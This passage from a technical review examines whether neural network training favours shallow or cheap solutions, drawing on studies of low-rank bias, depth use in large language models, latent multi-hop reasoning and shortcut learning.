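People who argue that training favours shallow solutions sometimes also cite work on rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, so a layer of rank 2 flattens its input onto a plane. Real matrices are rarely exactly flat, so Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, use a smoother measure, the effective rank:

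ρ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the matrix's total stretching that happens along direction i. Ten equally strong directions give log 10, or about 2.3, and a single dominant direction gives nearly 0.

Huh and colleagues found that deeper networks represent their inputs with lower effective rank, both before and after training. The pattern held across several optimisers, and also when they drew 100,000 random networks and kept the best. Repeated multiplication explains much of this pattern. If every layer passes one direction at full strength and another at half strength, the second falls to about a thousandth of its original strength after ten layers. Very deep networks also failed to fit simple high-rank linear functions that shallow networks fitted perfectly. Huh and colleagues attribute this failure to the low-rank bias, but couldn't rule out that a better optimiser would succeed.

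Each extra matrix multiplication reduces the rank, so the more layers a computation runs through, the less information it can carry. Training should therefore route complicated computations through fewer layers.

This doesn't follow from the experiments. Huh and colleagues compared shallow networks with deep ones, not shallow and deep solutions within the same network. Rank also doesn't measure how many steps a computation takes. Copying the input unchanged takes no steps but has the highest possible rank, while a thousand-step calculation that tracks a single number could have a very low one. Huh and colleagues make claims only about the representations, not about how simple the learned function is. In a small experiment with linear networks, skip connections largely stopped the decline in effective rank, which levelled off after about eight layers.

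### Weight decay as a rival explanation

Low rank may have more to do with the size of the weights than with depth. Galanti, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks*, conclude that weight decay is essential for the low-rank bias they find in weight matrices, and that this bias has only a marginal effect on test performance. An earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (2022), sets out the mechanism. In a fully connected layer, each training example contributes an update of rank 1, so a batch of B examples contributes at most rank B. Weight decay gradually erases old updates, so the weight matrix ends up close to one with a rank of at most

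B · log(2/ε) / (2μλ)

where μ is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay and ε is the allowed error in the approximation. Smaller batches, faster learning and stronger decay all lower this limit, and in experiments they lowered the measured rank of ResNets, VGG networks and small vision transformers. Without weight decay, batch size made little difference. The formula itself is often too loose to matter. With the batch size (128), initial learning rate (0.1) and weight decay (0.0005) from the minimal-depth experiments, and ε = 0.3, the limit is over two million, when the layers were a few hundred channels wide.

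The same paper reviews a theorem that suggests another explanation for minimal depth. Timor, Vardi and Shamir proved that if a network of depth L′ can separate the data, then in the smallest-norm solution for a deeper network of depth L, the top L − L′ layers have rank at most 2. A preference for small weights could therefore produce a network that separates the data in its early layers and only compresses the result in later ones, without any preference for speed. Every run in the minimal-depth experiments used weight decay, so they can't distinguish a preference for small weights from a preference for speed.

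Removing weight decay might not be enough to separate them either. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied a simplified classifier without weight decay, made of freely adjustable features followed by several linear layers, and the rank of its output still fell as they added layers. Their explanation again involves the size of the weights. With K classes and L linear layers, a solution of rank r produces outputs larger than the usual full-rank solution by a factor of

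((K − 1)/r)^(L/2)

for the same parameter norm. With ten classes, four layers and a rank of 3, the factor is 9. Larger outputs mean more confident answers and a lower training error, so gradient descent can favour low rank even when nothing penalises large weights. Greater width pushed the other way, towards higher rank, which may be why such solutions are uncommon in practice. If networks trained without weight decay still separated their classes by the seventh layer, this kind of advantage could be the reason.

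## Do large language models use the depth they have?

Large language models have dozens of layers and, unlike image classifiers, are regularly asked questions that take several steps to answer. If a model must answer without writing out the intermediate steps, it has to do all of them in one forward pass. Researchers can then check whether it uses more of its layers on harder questions.

### Skipping, reading and patching layers

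The bluntest method is to skip a layer. Researchers run a prompt normally and record what every layer adds to the residual stream. They then run it again without layer s and compute, for each later layer l,

‖Δₗ − Δ′ₗ‖ / ‖Δₗ‖

where Δₗ is what layer l added in the normal run and Δ′ₗ is what it added with layer s missing. A value near 0 means that layer l hardly relies on layer s. If a network solves a problem in stages that build on each other, many of these values should be large.

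The logit lens is a way to get predictions from a language model's middle layers. The model's last step turns the residual stream into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies this step early, for example after layer 20, skipping the remaining layers. The first layer at which the right answer gets the highest probability is an estimate of how much depth the model needed. This estimate can be too high because an earlier layer may hold the answer in a form that the last step can't decode.

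Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. For example, two stories might differ in one word, "brother" or "father", and have different answers. Researchers run the "father" story but replace the internal state at that word, after a chosen layer, with the state from the "brother" story. If the answer changes to match the "brother" story, later layers still depended on that position. If swaps after layer 20 no longer change the answer, the information had already moved to other positions by then.

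### A second half that mostly adjusts the answer

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, applied such methods to Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. Most of their main results come from the 70-billion-weight Llama on ten grade-school maths problems. Relative to the size of the residual stream, each layer's contribution stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and recovered only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers after it. Skipping it only for earlier tokens barely changed the computation for later tokens.

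Skipping the late layers damaged the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping earlier ones. The late layers therefore do useful work, but mostly independently of each other. They seem to refine the final prediction, since the logit lens readout moves steadily towards it from the middle of the model onwards. So the model uses the computation in its second half but not much of the serial depth. A general bias towards doing less computation wouldn't produce this pattern.

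Csordás and colleagues then tested whether harder questions had a higher depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by how much each layer affects later computation. The score didn't rise with the number of hops (facts to be chained together) in a question, or with the difficulty level of competition maths problems. In a simple arithmetic problem, all the numbers stayed important until about the middle of the network, whereas a step-by-step calculation would have used the later numbers in later layers.

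This is good evidence against step-by-step calculation, but weaker evidence against composition in general. As with the card shuffles, a network that combines neighbouring pairs in parallel needs only one more level when the number of steps doubles. An average over all the layers, taken on 20 questions of each difficulty, could easily miss one extra level.

To see what larger models do with their extra layers, Csordás and colleagues tried to predict the internal states of a 14-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-weight one, using a linear map for every pair of layers. Layers at the same relative position matched best, such as the middle layers of both models. They conclude that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers. However, the match is only approximate, and the test could miss a new computation that took up a small part of the internal state.

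Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, put numbers on this across the Qwen 2.5 family. They defined effective depth in three ways: the layer where updates switch from mostly erasing existing features to strengthening them, the layer where the logit lens gets halfway to the final prediction, and the layer where its top five tokens begin to overlap with the final five. These are the results on grade-school maths, as a share of all layers:

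| Base model | Layers | Switch to strengthening | Halfway to final prediction | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (maths version) | 28 | 61% | 82% | 86% |
| 7B (maths version) | 28 | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| 14B | 48 | 65% | 85% | 96% |
| 32B | 64 | 73% | 91% | 94% |

Hu and colleagues call the ratio stable, which is fair for the two logit-lens measures but overstates its stability on the other. Depending on the measure, the unused share of the layers could be more than half or less than a tenth. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5B model, one logit-lens measure puts the effective depth at layer 1 and the other puts it at layer 23.

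A stable ratio also means that bigger models use more layers. By the first measure, the number of layers used rises from 17 in the smallest model to 47 in the largest. It should have stayed about the same under the minimal depth hypothesis from the image experiments.

Training these models to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long written reasoning didn't consistently increase their effective depth. This makes sense if the trained models improved because they write more tokens.

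### Why the loss falls as one over depth

If late layers only make small adjustments, it isn't obvious why developers include them. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compare three things extra layers could do. They could add new stages to a computation without changing the earlier ones. They could divide a smooth path into smaller steps. Or they could each apply a noisy version of the same correction, so that their errors partly cancel.

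In the Pythia family of open models, the middle layers turned the residual stream by small and fairly even angles, and the average turn shrank roughly in proportion to one over the number of layers. New stages wouldn't produce this. Liu and colleagues then fitted a formula to about 200 results from DeepMind's Chinchilla models, which vary in width and depth:

loss = a/m^α + b/ℓ^β + c/D^γ + L₀

Here m is the width, ℓ is the number of layers, D is the amount of training data and L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The best fit for β was 1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves the part of the loss due to depth.

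Averaging would explain an exponent of 1. Suppose each of ℓ layers makes 1/ℓ of the correction, with an independent error also proportional to 1/ℓ. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number, and the total error is proportional to √ℓ · 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it falls as 1/ℓ. For a smooth path, similar reasoning gives 1/ℓ³ once training has finished. Liu and colleagues found both exponents in small networks trained to imitate a 128-layer one. The exponent was about 1 when the imitated network's layers were unrelated, and it approached 3 when they were identical and training ran long enough.

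The formula assumes that the effects of width and depth are additive, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out other mechanisms that would give the same exponent. The loss is also an average over ordinary text, so a few tokens that need a long computation would hardly affect it.

Averaging across layers is compatible with computing in several stages. Liu and colleagues repeated a patching experiment in which a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". One group of layers gathered information about the Space Needle, and a later group extracted the city. Extra layers could enlarge each group without adding a new stage. This resembles the committee picture of residual networks, except that there are several committees in sequence.

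### Do harder family relations take more layers?

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* that earlier studies defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens to detect changes in depth. Their own tests use short family stories in which the model has to chain 2 to 10 relationships. Each story ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the answer is one token, so the model has to do all the relevant work before producing it.

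In several of the larger models tested, including Llama 3.1 8B and a 14-billion-weight model from Microsoft's Phi family, the right answer became readable several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference and did badly at the task. Patching showed that information generally moved out of the changed word at an earlier layer in longer stories, which leaves more layers for combining it with the rest of the story.

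Curth and colleagues call this limited evidence. More relationships also don't always mean more work, because adding a sibling to a chain usually leaves the final relationship unchanged. The logit lens also showed that one Phi model got up to 50% of the ten-step stories right at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last layer, where it often predicted a blank to fill in. Its late layers were adapting the answer to an expected format, which made it less accurate.

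The effect was clearer after finetuning (further training on a narrow task). Curth and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. When they updated all the weights, the larger models solved long chains at noticeably later layers than short ones and mixed information across much more of the network. They also lost their general language ability. When the researchers made only small changes, and only to the attention layers, the models kept this ability and answered at similar depths regardless of chain length. Patching still showed longer chains using more layers.

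These models had the same architecture before and after finetuning, so architecture alone can't have determined how much depth they used. Part of the usual pattern may come from training to predict all kinds of text. Csordás and colleagues found something similar in small transformers trained from scratch on maths problems. Those models did use more depth for later steps, and they used more of their layers on the answer when they weren't also trained to predict the question, which is mostly unpredictable.

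### Deduction with up to 128 layers

In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained networks on logic problems made of Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "if A and B, then C". The network is given some facts and rules and has to predict whether a statement follows from them. The proof depth is the number of rounds of applying the rules needed to reach the statement. For example, from the facts A and B and the rules "if A and B, then C" and "if C, then D", C follows in one round and D in two. The TC0 limit applies to such problems in general, but not to those of limited proof depth.

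Random problems of this kind contain clues to their answers. For instance, the more often a statement appears in a problem, the more likely it is to be provable (a correlation of 0.43). Vompa and Tammet added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers, which reduced this correlation to 0.08. They let the network process the whole problem at once instead of from left to right. They also trained the same network both to answer immediately and to write out the derivation, but prevented the immediate answer from using the derivation.

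Vompa and Tammet compared immediate answers with written reasoning in networks of 8 to 128 layers. With 8 layers, immediate answers were less accurate. As the number of layers grew, the gap closed for proofs of up to six rounds, the greatest depth in training, even on problems generated differently from the training problems. Intermediate conclusions also became easier to read from the network's internal states, which suggests that it was deriving them. For proofs of 7 to 12 rounds, written reasoning still did better.

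Gradient descent can therefore train a very deep transformer to use its depth, at least in a small synthetic setting and with a lot of help. Training on written derivations added about 19 percentage points to the accuracy of immediate answers in 8-layer networks, on proofs of up to six rounds. On the same proofs, the nearly identical pairs added about 7 points when combined with the derivations and nothing without them. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a network which relies entirely on misleading patterns has nothing left to learn from once those patterns are gone. If so, the deeper solution was hard to find, and the fact that ordinary training didn't find it doesn't show that training favoured an equally good shallower one.

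### Recalling two facts in one pass

Large language models have struggled for years with questions that require one lookup followed by another, even though two lookups should fit easily into dozens of layers. For example, to name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon.

A model can also answer correctly without reasoning through each step. Asked which country hosted the Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it may answer "the United States" only because her name and the country often appear together. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose starting point and answer may have appeared together in the training data.

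*Hopping Too Late* (Biran and colleagues, 2024) traces some of the failures to timing. In Llama 2 13B, the early layers resolve the first fact and later layers look up the second. Biran and colleagues patched the internal state from a later layer into an earlier one, so that it passed through the layers in between again. This corrected some wrong answers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly finds that models retrieve the intermediate fact but the higher layers often don't use it.

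A model can run out of depth even when its late layers seem underused. Each layer has its own weights, so a computation that needs a fact at layer 30 can't use one stored in layer 15. Storing the fact again would take more weights. This explanation doesn't require a preference for few serial steps. A network that grokked a two-hop task, described later, had the same problem.

Other failures have little to do with the number of layers. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, finetuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one, even though both tasks require two hops.

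Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens and gave them an even easier test. The prompt states the birth years of three people and says that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. The model then has to complete "Bob was born in the year of". No model reliably beat guessing. The best, transformers with 32 layers, got about 50% right, where guessing gets 33%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage. Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may well learn the skill and recommends including reasoning examples early in training. On this view, models learn the two-step solution late, and there is no evidence that training disfavours it.

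Newer models support this view. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested models on chains of real facts, choosing questions that are hard to answer by association:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance on four hops. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026) reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could manage roughly four or five hops even when some of the facts were fairly obscure, compared with two or three for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The post suggests that looped models may be especially good at such questions because they get several chances to look up facts stored in early layers. Using broader tests, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier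 AI Models* finds that the length of tasks that models can do without written reasoning doubles about once a year, and puts it at about three minutes of human work for GPT-5.5.

Depth wasn't the only limit in Greenblatt's tests. The scores for Gemini and Opus in the table come from prompts that end with the numbers from 1 to 300. Without this filler, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%. Filler, as noted earlier, adds no depth. And when Greenblatt put tables with all the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than three-quarters of the four-hop ones. Recalling the facts seems to be harder than chaining them. (Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's written reasoning completely and notes a small chance that some of it went undetected.)

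### Why late layers have so little influence

The design of standard transformers would weaken late layers even if training favoured neither shallow nor deep solutions. Suppose every layer adds an update of length 1 in a random direction. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates that the residual stream has a length of about √L after L layers. The fifth layer therefore adds its update to a stream of length 2 and turns it by about 27 degrees, while the 65th adds an update of the same length to a stream of length 8 and turns it by only about 7 degrees.

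A late layer could compensate by producing larger outputs, but *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) explains that two common features of transformers make this difficult. Most language models use pre-normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it enters each layer. The layer's input therefore doesn't show how large an update is needed, and the layer can only produce larger updates by having larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Figliolia and Millidge built a network that stores the size of the residual stream separately, so that every layer can change the stream's direction by a controlled amount. It outperformed ordinary transformers, especially when the networks were deep.

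*DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of how much the design matters. They trained ten kinds of transformer, each with about 400 million weights, in shapes ranging from wide with 16 layers to narrow with 70. They used the same training data throughout and the best learning rate for each design. Two designs changed how layers pass on information. Hyper-connections keep several residual streams and mix them, and full attention residuals let each layer vary how much it takes from every earlier layer.

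| Design | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Strong links between late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-normalisation | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% |

The last column gives the share of layer pairs in the last three-quarters of the 32-layer networks for which skipping the earlier layer changed the later one's contribution by more than 45%. The standard design got worse as Wang and colleagues made the networks deeper and narrower, while the other two kept improving up to 70 layers. If gradient descent simply preferred shallow solutions, changing the connections shouldn't have made this much difference. But most pairs still had weak links in every design, and stronger links don't prove that a network is carrying out a longer procedure.

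Experiments on normalisation support the same conclusion. *SiameseNorm* (2026) changed the normalisation scheme and found that removing any layer then did more damage. The effect was also pronounced on arithmetic. *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that standard pre-normalised networks stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, while a modified design continued to improve. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied only the number of layers, from 12 to 32, and found that late layers in the deeper networks passed their input on almost unchanged.

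The growth of the residual stream can't be the whole explanation. LayerNorm scaling, a method designed to counteract this growth, divides the input of layer l by √l. It made little difference to depth use in Wang and colleagues' experiments, and in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) it shifted the depth score towards earlier layers. Starting with a shallow network and adding layers during training did raise the score in most cases. The finished networks had as many layers as the ordinary ones, so depth use also depends on the course of training.

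An architecture that weakens late layers biases training towards shallower solutions, whatever the cause. But this bias limits how much layers build on each other, not how much they compute, and developers can reduce it. Wang and colleagues note that recent large models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, are adopting designs related to those that made better use of depth.

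## Are shortcut features chosen because they are cheap to compute?

Measurements of depth rarely compare two solutions to the same task, but researchers can make this comparison using data in which two features predict the label. Suppose the background of a photograph predicts the label as well as the animal in front of it does. A network can then fit the training images with either feature, and researchers can find out which one it uses by testing it on images where the two disagree. Networks often use the feature that people consider superficial. However, a feature can be easy in several ways, and most of them have little to do with the number of steps the network needs. Choosing the superficial feature therefore doesn't necessarily show a preference for less computation.

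### Stars, moons and overlapping words

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. One of its examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there.

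They also trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons. In training, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the locations, and its accuracy fell to chance when the locations no longer matched the shapes. It could also have counted white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Recognising shapes probably takes the most computation, but classifying by location or by size needs only one weighted sum of the pixels. A difference in computation therefore can't explain why the network learned location rather than size.

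The best-known example from language concerns whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", and a model could get this right just by checking that every word of the second sentence appears in the first. But the same check also accepts "The actor was paid by the judge", which doesn't imply it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS from sentence pairs like these. BERT, a leading language model at the time, got 84% on an ordinary test but did far worse than chance (50%) on HANS whenever word overlap gave the wrong answer:

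| How the second sentence overlaps with the first | Accuracy when overlap gives the right answer | Accuracy when it gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same words in a different arrangement | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken run of words | 99% | 4% |
| A complete clause or phrase | 98% | 16% |

Of the roughly 393,000 pairs in the training set, only 261 contradicted the overlap rule, while 2,158 supported it. In about half of the 261, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, so a model could handle them with another crude rule. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS, BERT got essentially everything right. When they left some sentence types out of the added pairs, its accuracy on those types ranged from near-perfect to 0%.

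BERT could therefore represent a better rule. McCoy and colleagues think that it already had the relevant grammatical information from its earlier training, in which case using this information might have taken little extra computation. They mostly blame the training data, which gave the model too little reason to use it. Larger models haven't escaped the problem. According to Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, today's large language models still exploit shortcuts specific to their datasets. (A later section looks at the heuristics inside such models.)

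### When a simple feature hides the others

In real data it is hard to know how well each feature predicts the label or how complex it is. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, therefore built datasets in which they controlled both. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. In one dataset, the first number was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separated the classes. Each of the other 49 numbers also determined the class, but the two classes alternated across five bands, which takes four cuts to separate. Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces, here cuts, that a classifier needs to make the best use of it. (They also rotated the data, so that a network had to find the features for itself.)

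To see which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of one feature across the test examples, which broke its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature lowered the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex features had no effect, even though any one of them was enough to predict the label. The results were the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and in a version with 249 complex features. When the simple feature was removed, the networks learned the complex ones and classified every example correctly.

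These experiments come close to the test of a true preference described at the start, because both kinds of feature fit the data equally well and the networks could learn either. But training may not have given the networks a fair chance to learn the slower features. Once the simple feature has brought the training error close to zero, little error remains to drive further learning. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the usual loss function tends to make networks stop learning as soon as a simple predictor works.

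In another experiment, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while each complex feature, now with seven bands, was always right. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and got about 95% accuracy on new examples. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they must have memorised many of the examples that the simple feature got wrong. This is hard to reconcile with a preference for little computation, since memorising many separate exceptions presumably takes a fair amount of computation.

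Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a similar trade-off with a definition of difficulty closer to depth. They call a feature difficult if extracting it takes a more complex network. Their easy feature needed one weighted sum, while their difficult one needed an XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on and takes a hidden layer to compute. A network with several hidden layers favoured the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the difficult one matched it 90%.

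This result fits a bias against depth, but XOR is also harder to learn. Neither input alone predicts the label, so gradient descent has little useful signal at first. Hermann and Lampinen could often predict which feature a network would prefer by examining the network before training. They gave images to untrained networks with random weights and tested how well a simple classifier could read each feature from the later layers. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. When two of these features predicted the label equally well, the trained networks preferred the one that had been easier to read before training. This order isn't fixed, since networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, tend to prefer texture to shape.

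### Availability can outweigh accuracy

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that earlier work had often mixed. Predictivity is how often a feature indicates the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input. In their main experiments, they varied availability simply by making one feature stronger. Each input was a list of 100 numbers,

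x = αₛzₛwₛ + α꜀z꜀w꜀

where zₛ and z꜀ are the values of the shortcut and core features, wₛ and w꜀ are the random directions that carry them, and αₛ and α꜀ are their strengths. The core feature predicted the label 90% of the time and the shortcut at most 90%.

Some reliance on the shortcut is sensible, because two imperfect features together give better predictions than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore calculated how much the best possible classifier would rely on the shortcut and counted only the excess as bias. When the features were equally predictive, networks favoured the stronger one. When the shortcut was much stronger, they favoured it even if it was less predictive. For instance, they were biased towards a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core feature. Linear networks showed little bias, but adding one nonlinear hidden layer produced it, and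 deeper networks were more biased.

A feature's strength also mattered in images. A ResNet-18 was trained to classify pictures of a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape predicted the label. The network relied more on the circle's colour when the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, even when the square's colour was more predictive. In a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, networks relied more on the bird when Hermann and colleagues enlarged it, removed patches of the background or took away the background's colour.

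A network can extract either a strong feature or a weak one with one weighted sum, so using the strong one saves no steps or operations. Only one of the paper's experiments, in an appendix, varied something like depth. It passed one feature through a stack of random nonlinear layers before adding it to the input, so that a network had to undo more layers to recover it. Networks preferred the feature buried under fewer layers.

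Across these experiments, "easy" had at least five meanings:

| Experiment | What made a feature easy | Fewest hidden layers needed (easy, hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, one cut or five bands | Fewer linear pieces | 0, 1 |
| Shah and colleagues, five or seven bands | Fewer linear pieces | 1, 1 |
| Hermann and Lampinen | No XOR | 0, 1 |
| Hermann and colleagues, main experiments | Greater strength | 0, 0 |
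| Hermann and colleagues, circles and squares | More pixels | About the same |
| Hermann and colleagues, buried features | Fewer layers to undo | More for the buried feature |

In the second row, one hidden layer is enough for either feature, yet the networks relied entirely on the five-band feature rather than the seven-band one. A preference for fewer layers can't explain this. A preference for less total computation might explain it, because seven bands take more hidden units than five, but so might a preference for short descriptions. Similarly, Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer comes to rely almost entirely on a one-cut feature and ignores an equally predictive one with three bands. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) extends this kind of result, defining a simple network as one whose output depends on only a few directions in the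 input. In a network with one hidden layer, every input passes through that same layer, so the preference can't reduce the number of serial steps.

### Prediction depth

Testing directly whether networks reach their answers on easy examples in fewer layers requires a measure of depth for each example. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) introduced one, called prediction depth, in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. At each layer, they find the 30 training images whose internal representations are most similar to that of the image being classified, and take the most common label among them. The prediction depth is the first layer at which this label matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it through all later layers. If the labels at successive layers are cat, dog, cat, dog, dog and the network's final answer is "dog", the prediction depth is the fourth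 of these layers.

Baldock and colleagues measured prediction depth in three kinds of network on four sets of small images. It was low for clear, typical images and high for confusing or mislabelled ones. On average, networks learned images with low prediction depths earlier in training. When 40% of the training labels were random, networks early in training gave these images their original labels and only later learned the random ones. In a fully trained network, the votes shifted in the same way, from the original labels in the early layers to the random ones in the late layers.

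The network seems to have misclassified some images with low prediction depths because it used a shortcut. For example, it classified some new images of birds in flight against a blue background early and nearly always wrongly. Baldock and colleagues say these birds "look like airplanes". If the blue background caused these errors, the network used a shortcut within its first layers, but they didn't test this by changing the background. A more systematic test would be to add a known shortcut to the training data and measure whether prediction depth falls.

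Prediction depth can't show why a network uses a feature. The images a network settles in few layers are mostly those it learned quickly, so a preference for features that need few layers and a preference for features that are learned quickly would produce the same correlation. The measure also gives only the layer at which similar images with the same label have come together, which may be before or after the network computes the feature that decides its answer. Baldock and colleagues picked out 100 images that had a high prediction depth when they were new to the network but a low one when they were in its training set. When these images were new, the vote at layer 4 was right 98% of the time and the network's final answer only 25%, so the later layers were overriding an answer that was already available.

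Another experiment by Baldock and colleagues suggests that early decisions depend on the training method. Standard training rewards a network for making the right answer score far above the alternatives. They instead used a loss that gives no further reward once the right answer scores highest, and made very small updates using all the training images at once. The resulting network grouped its training images by class only in the last layers. Gradient descent therefore doesn't always separate the classes as early as it can. Because they changed the loss and the optimiser together, it isn't clear which change mattered, and they acknowledge that many unknown factors may contribute.

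### The directions that gradient descent learns fastest

Shortcuts may instead win because gradient descent learns them quickly. The main theoretical tool for studying this is the neural tangent kernel, which measures, for any two inputs, how much a small training step on one would change the network's output on the other. In very wide networks it hardly changes during training, so researchers can divide what the network has to learn into fixed patterns and calculate how quickly it learns each one. With a squared-error loss, the remaining error on a pattern after time t is

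initial error × e^(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate and λ, called the pattern's eigenvalue, measures how strongly the kernel responds to it. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, the network will have removed 99% of the error on the first when 63% remains on the second.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that shortcuts are the patterns with large eigenvalues. They analyse linear networks trained on clustered data. In the bird dataset, for example, waterbirds on water form a large cluster and waterbirds on land a small one. In the simplest case, where the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to each other, the pattern for a cluster has the eigenvalue

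λ = V + πm²

and its weight in the fully trained network has the size

w = πm / (V + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the examples, m is the distance of its centre from zero and V is the average spread of the examples around their centres. Suppose V is 0.5 and m is 1. A cluster with 45% of the examples has an eigenvalue of 0.95 and a weight of 0.47, while one with 5% has an eigenvalue of 0.55 and a weight of 0.09. The network learns the common pattern less than twice as fast but ends up relying on it about five times as much.

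The imbalance in this model is permanent, because these weights give the lowest possible squared error for a linear network. A feature that was merely learned first could lose its lead with more training. Differences in computation don't explain the imbalance either, because a linear network computes every feature with one weighted sum.

Hermann and colleagues also used the kernel but proved that linear networks are unbiased. The results are compatible. Lim and colleagues point out that the earlier proof assumed very little spread within each class, and their formula does not depend on the cluster's share when V is zero. The papers also measure bias differently. Hermann and colleagues subtract the reliance on the shortcut that an optimal classifier would have, whereas the reliance Lim and colleagues describe is the best a linear network can do on biased data.

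For a network with one hidden layer and ReLU, a common nonlinear function, Hermann and colleagues derive an approximate rule that the network depends more on whichever feature has the larger product of strength and separation between the classes. Under this rule, a feature that is right 85% of the time has more influence than one that is right 90% of the time if it is more than about 1.24 times as strong. The rule gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and it doesn't include how much computation each feature takes.

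The kernel account is less well supported for ordinary networks. Lim and colleagues found that in pretrained ResNet-18s, the shortcut labels matched the kernel's fast patterns better than the true labels did. But they chose the shortcut labels using the network's own predictions, so some agreement is unsurprising. Eigenvalues also don't always predict the final result. In the formulas above, moving a cluster's centre further from zero always speeds up learning but can reduce the cluster's final weight.

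Other experiments suggest that the learning process affects which features networks rely on. Li and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits, where colour was the shortcut. The networks learned colour first, and shape became dominant only later. Smaller batches, which make the updates noisier, reduced the reliance on colour. Batch size doesn't change how much computation either feature needs, although it could conceivably change how strongly training favours features that need less.

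### Separating cheap to compute from quick to learn

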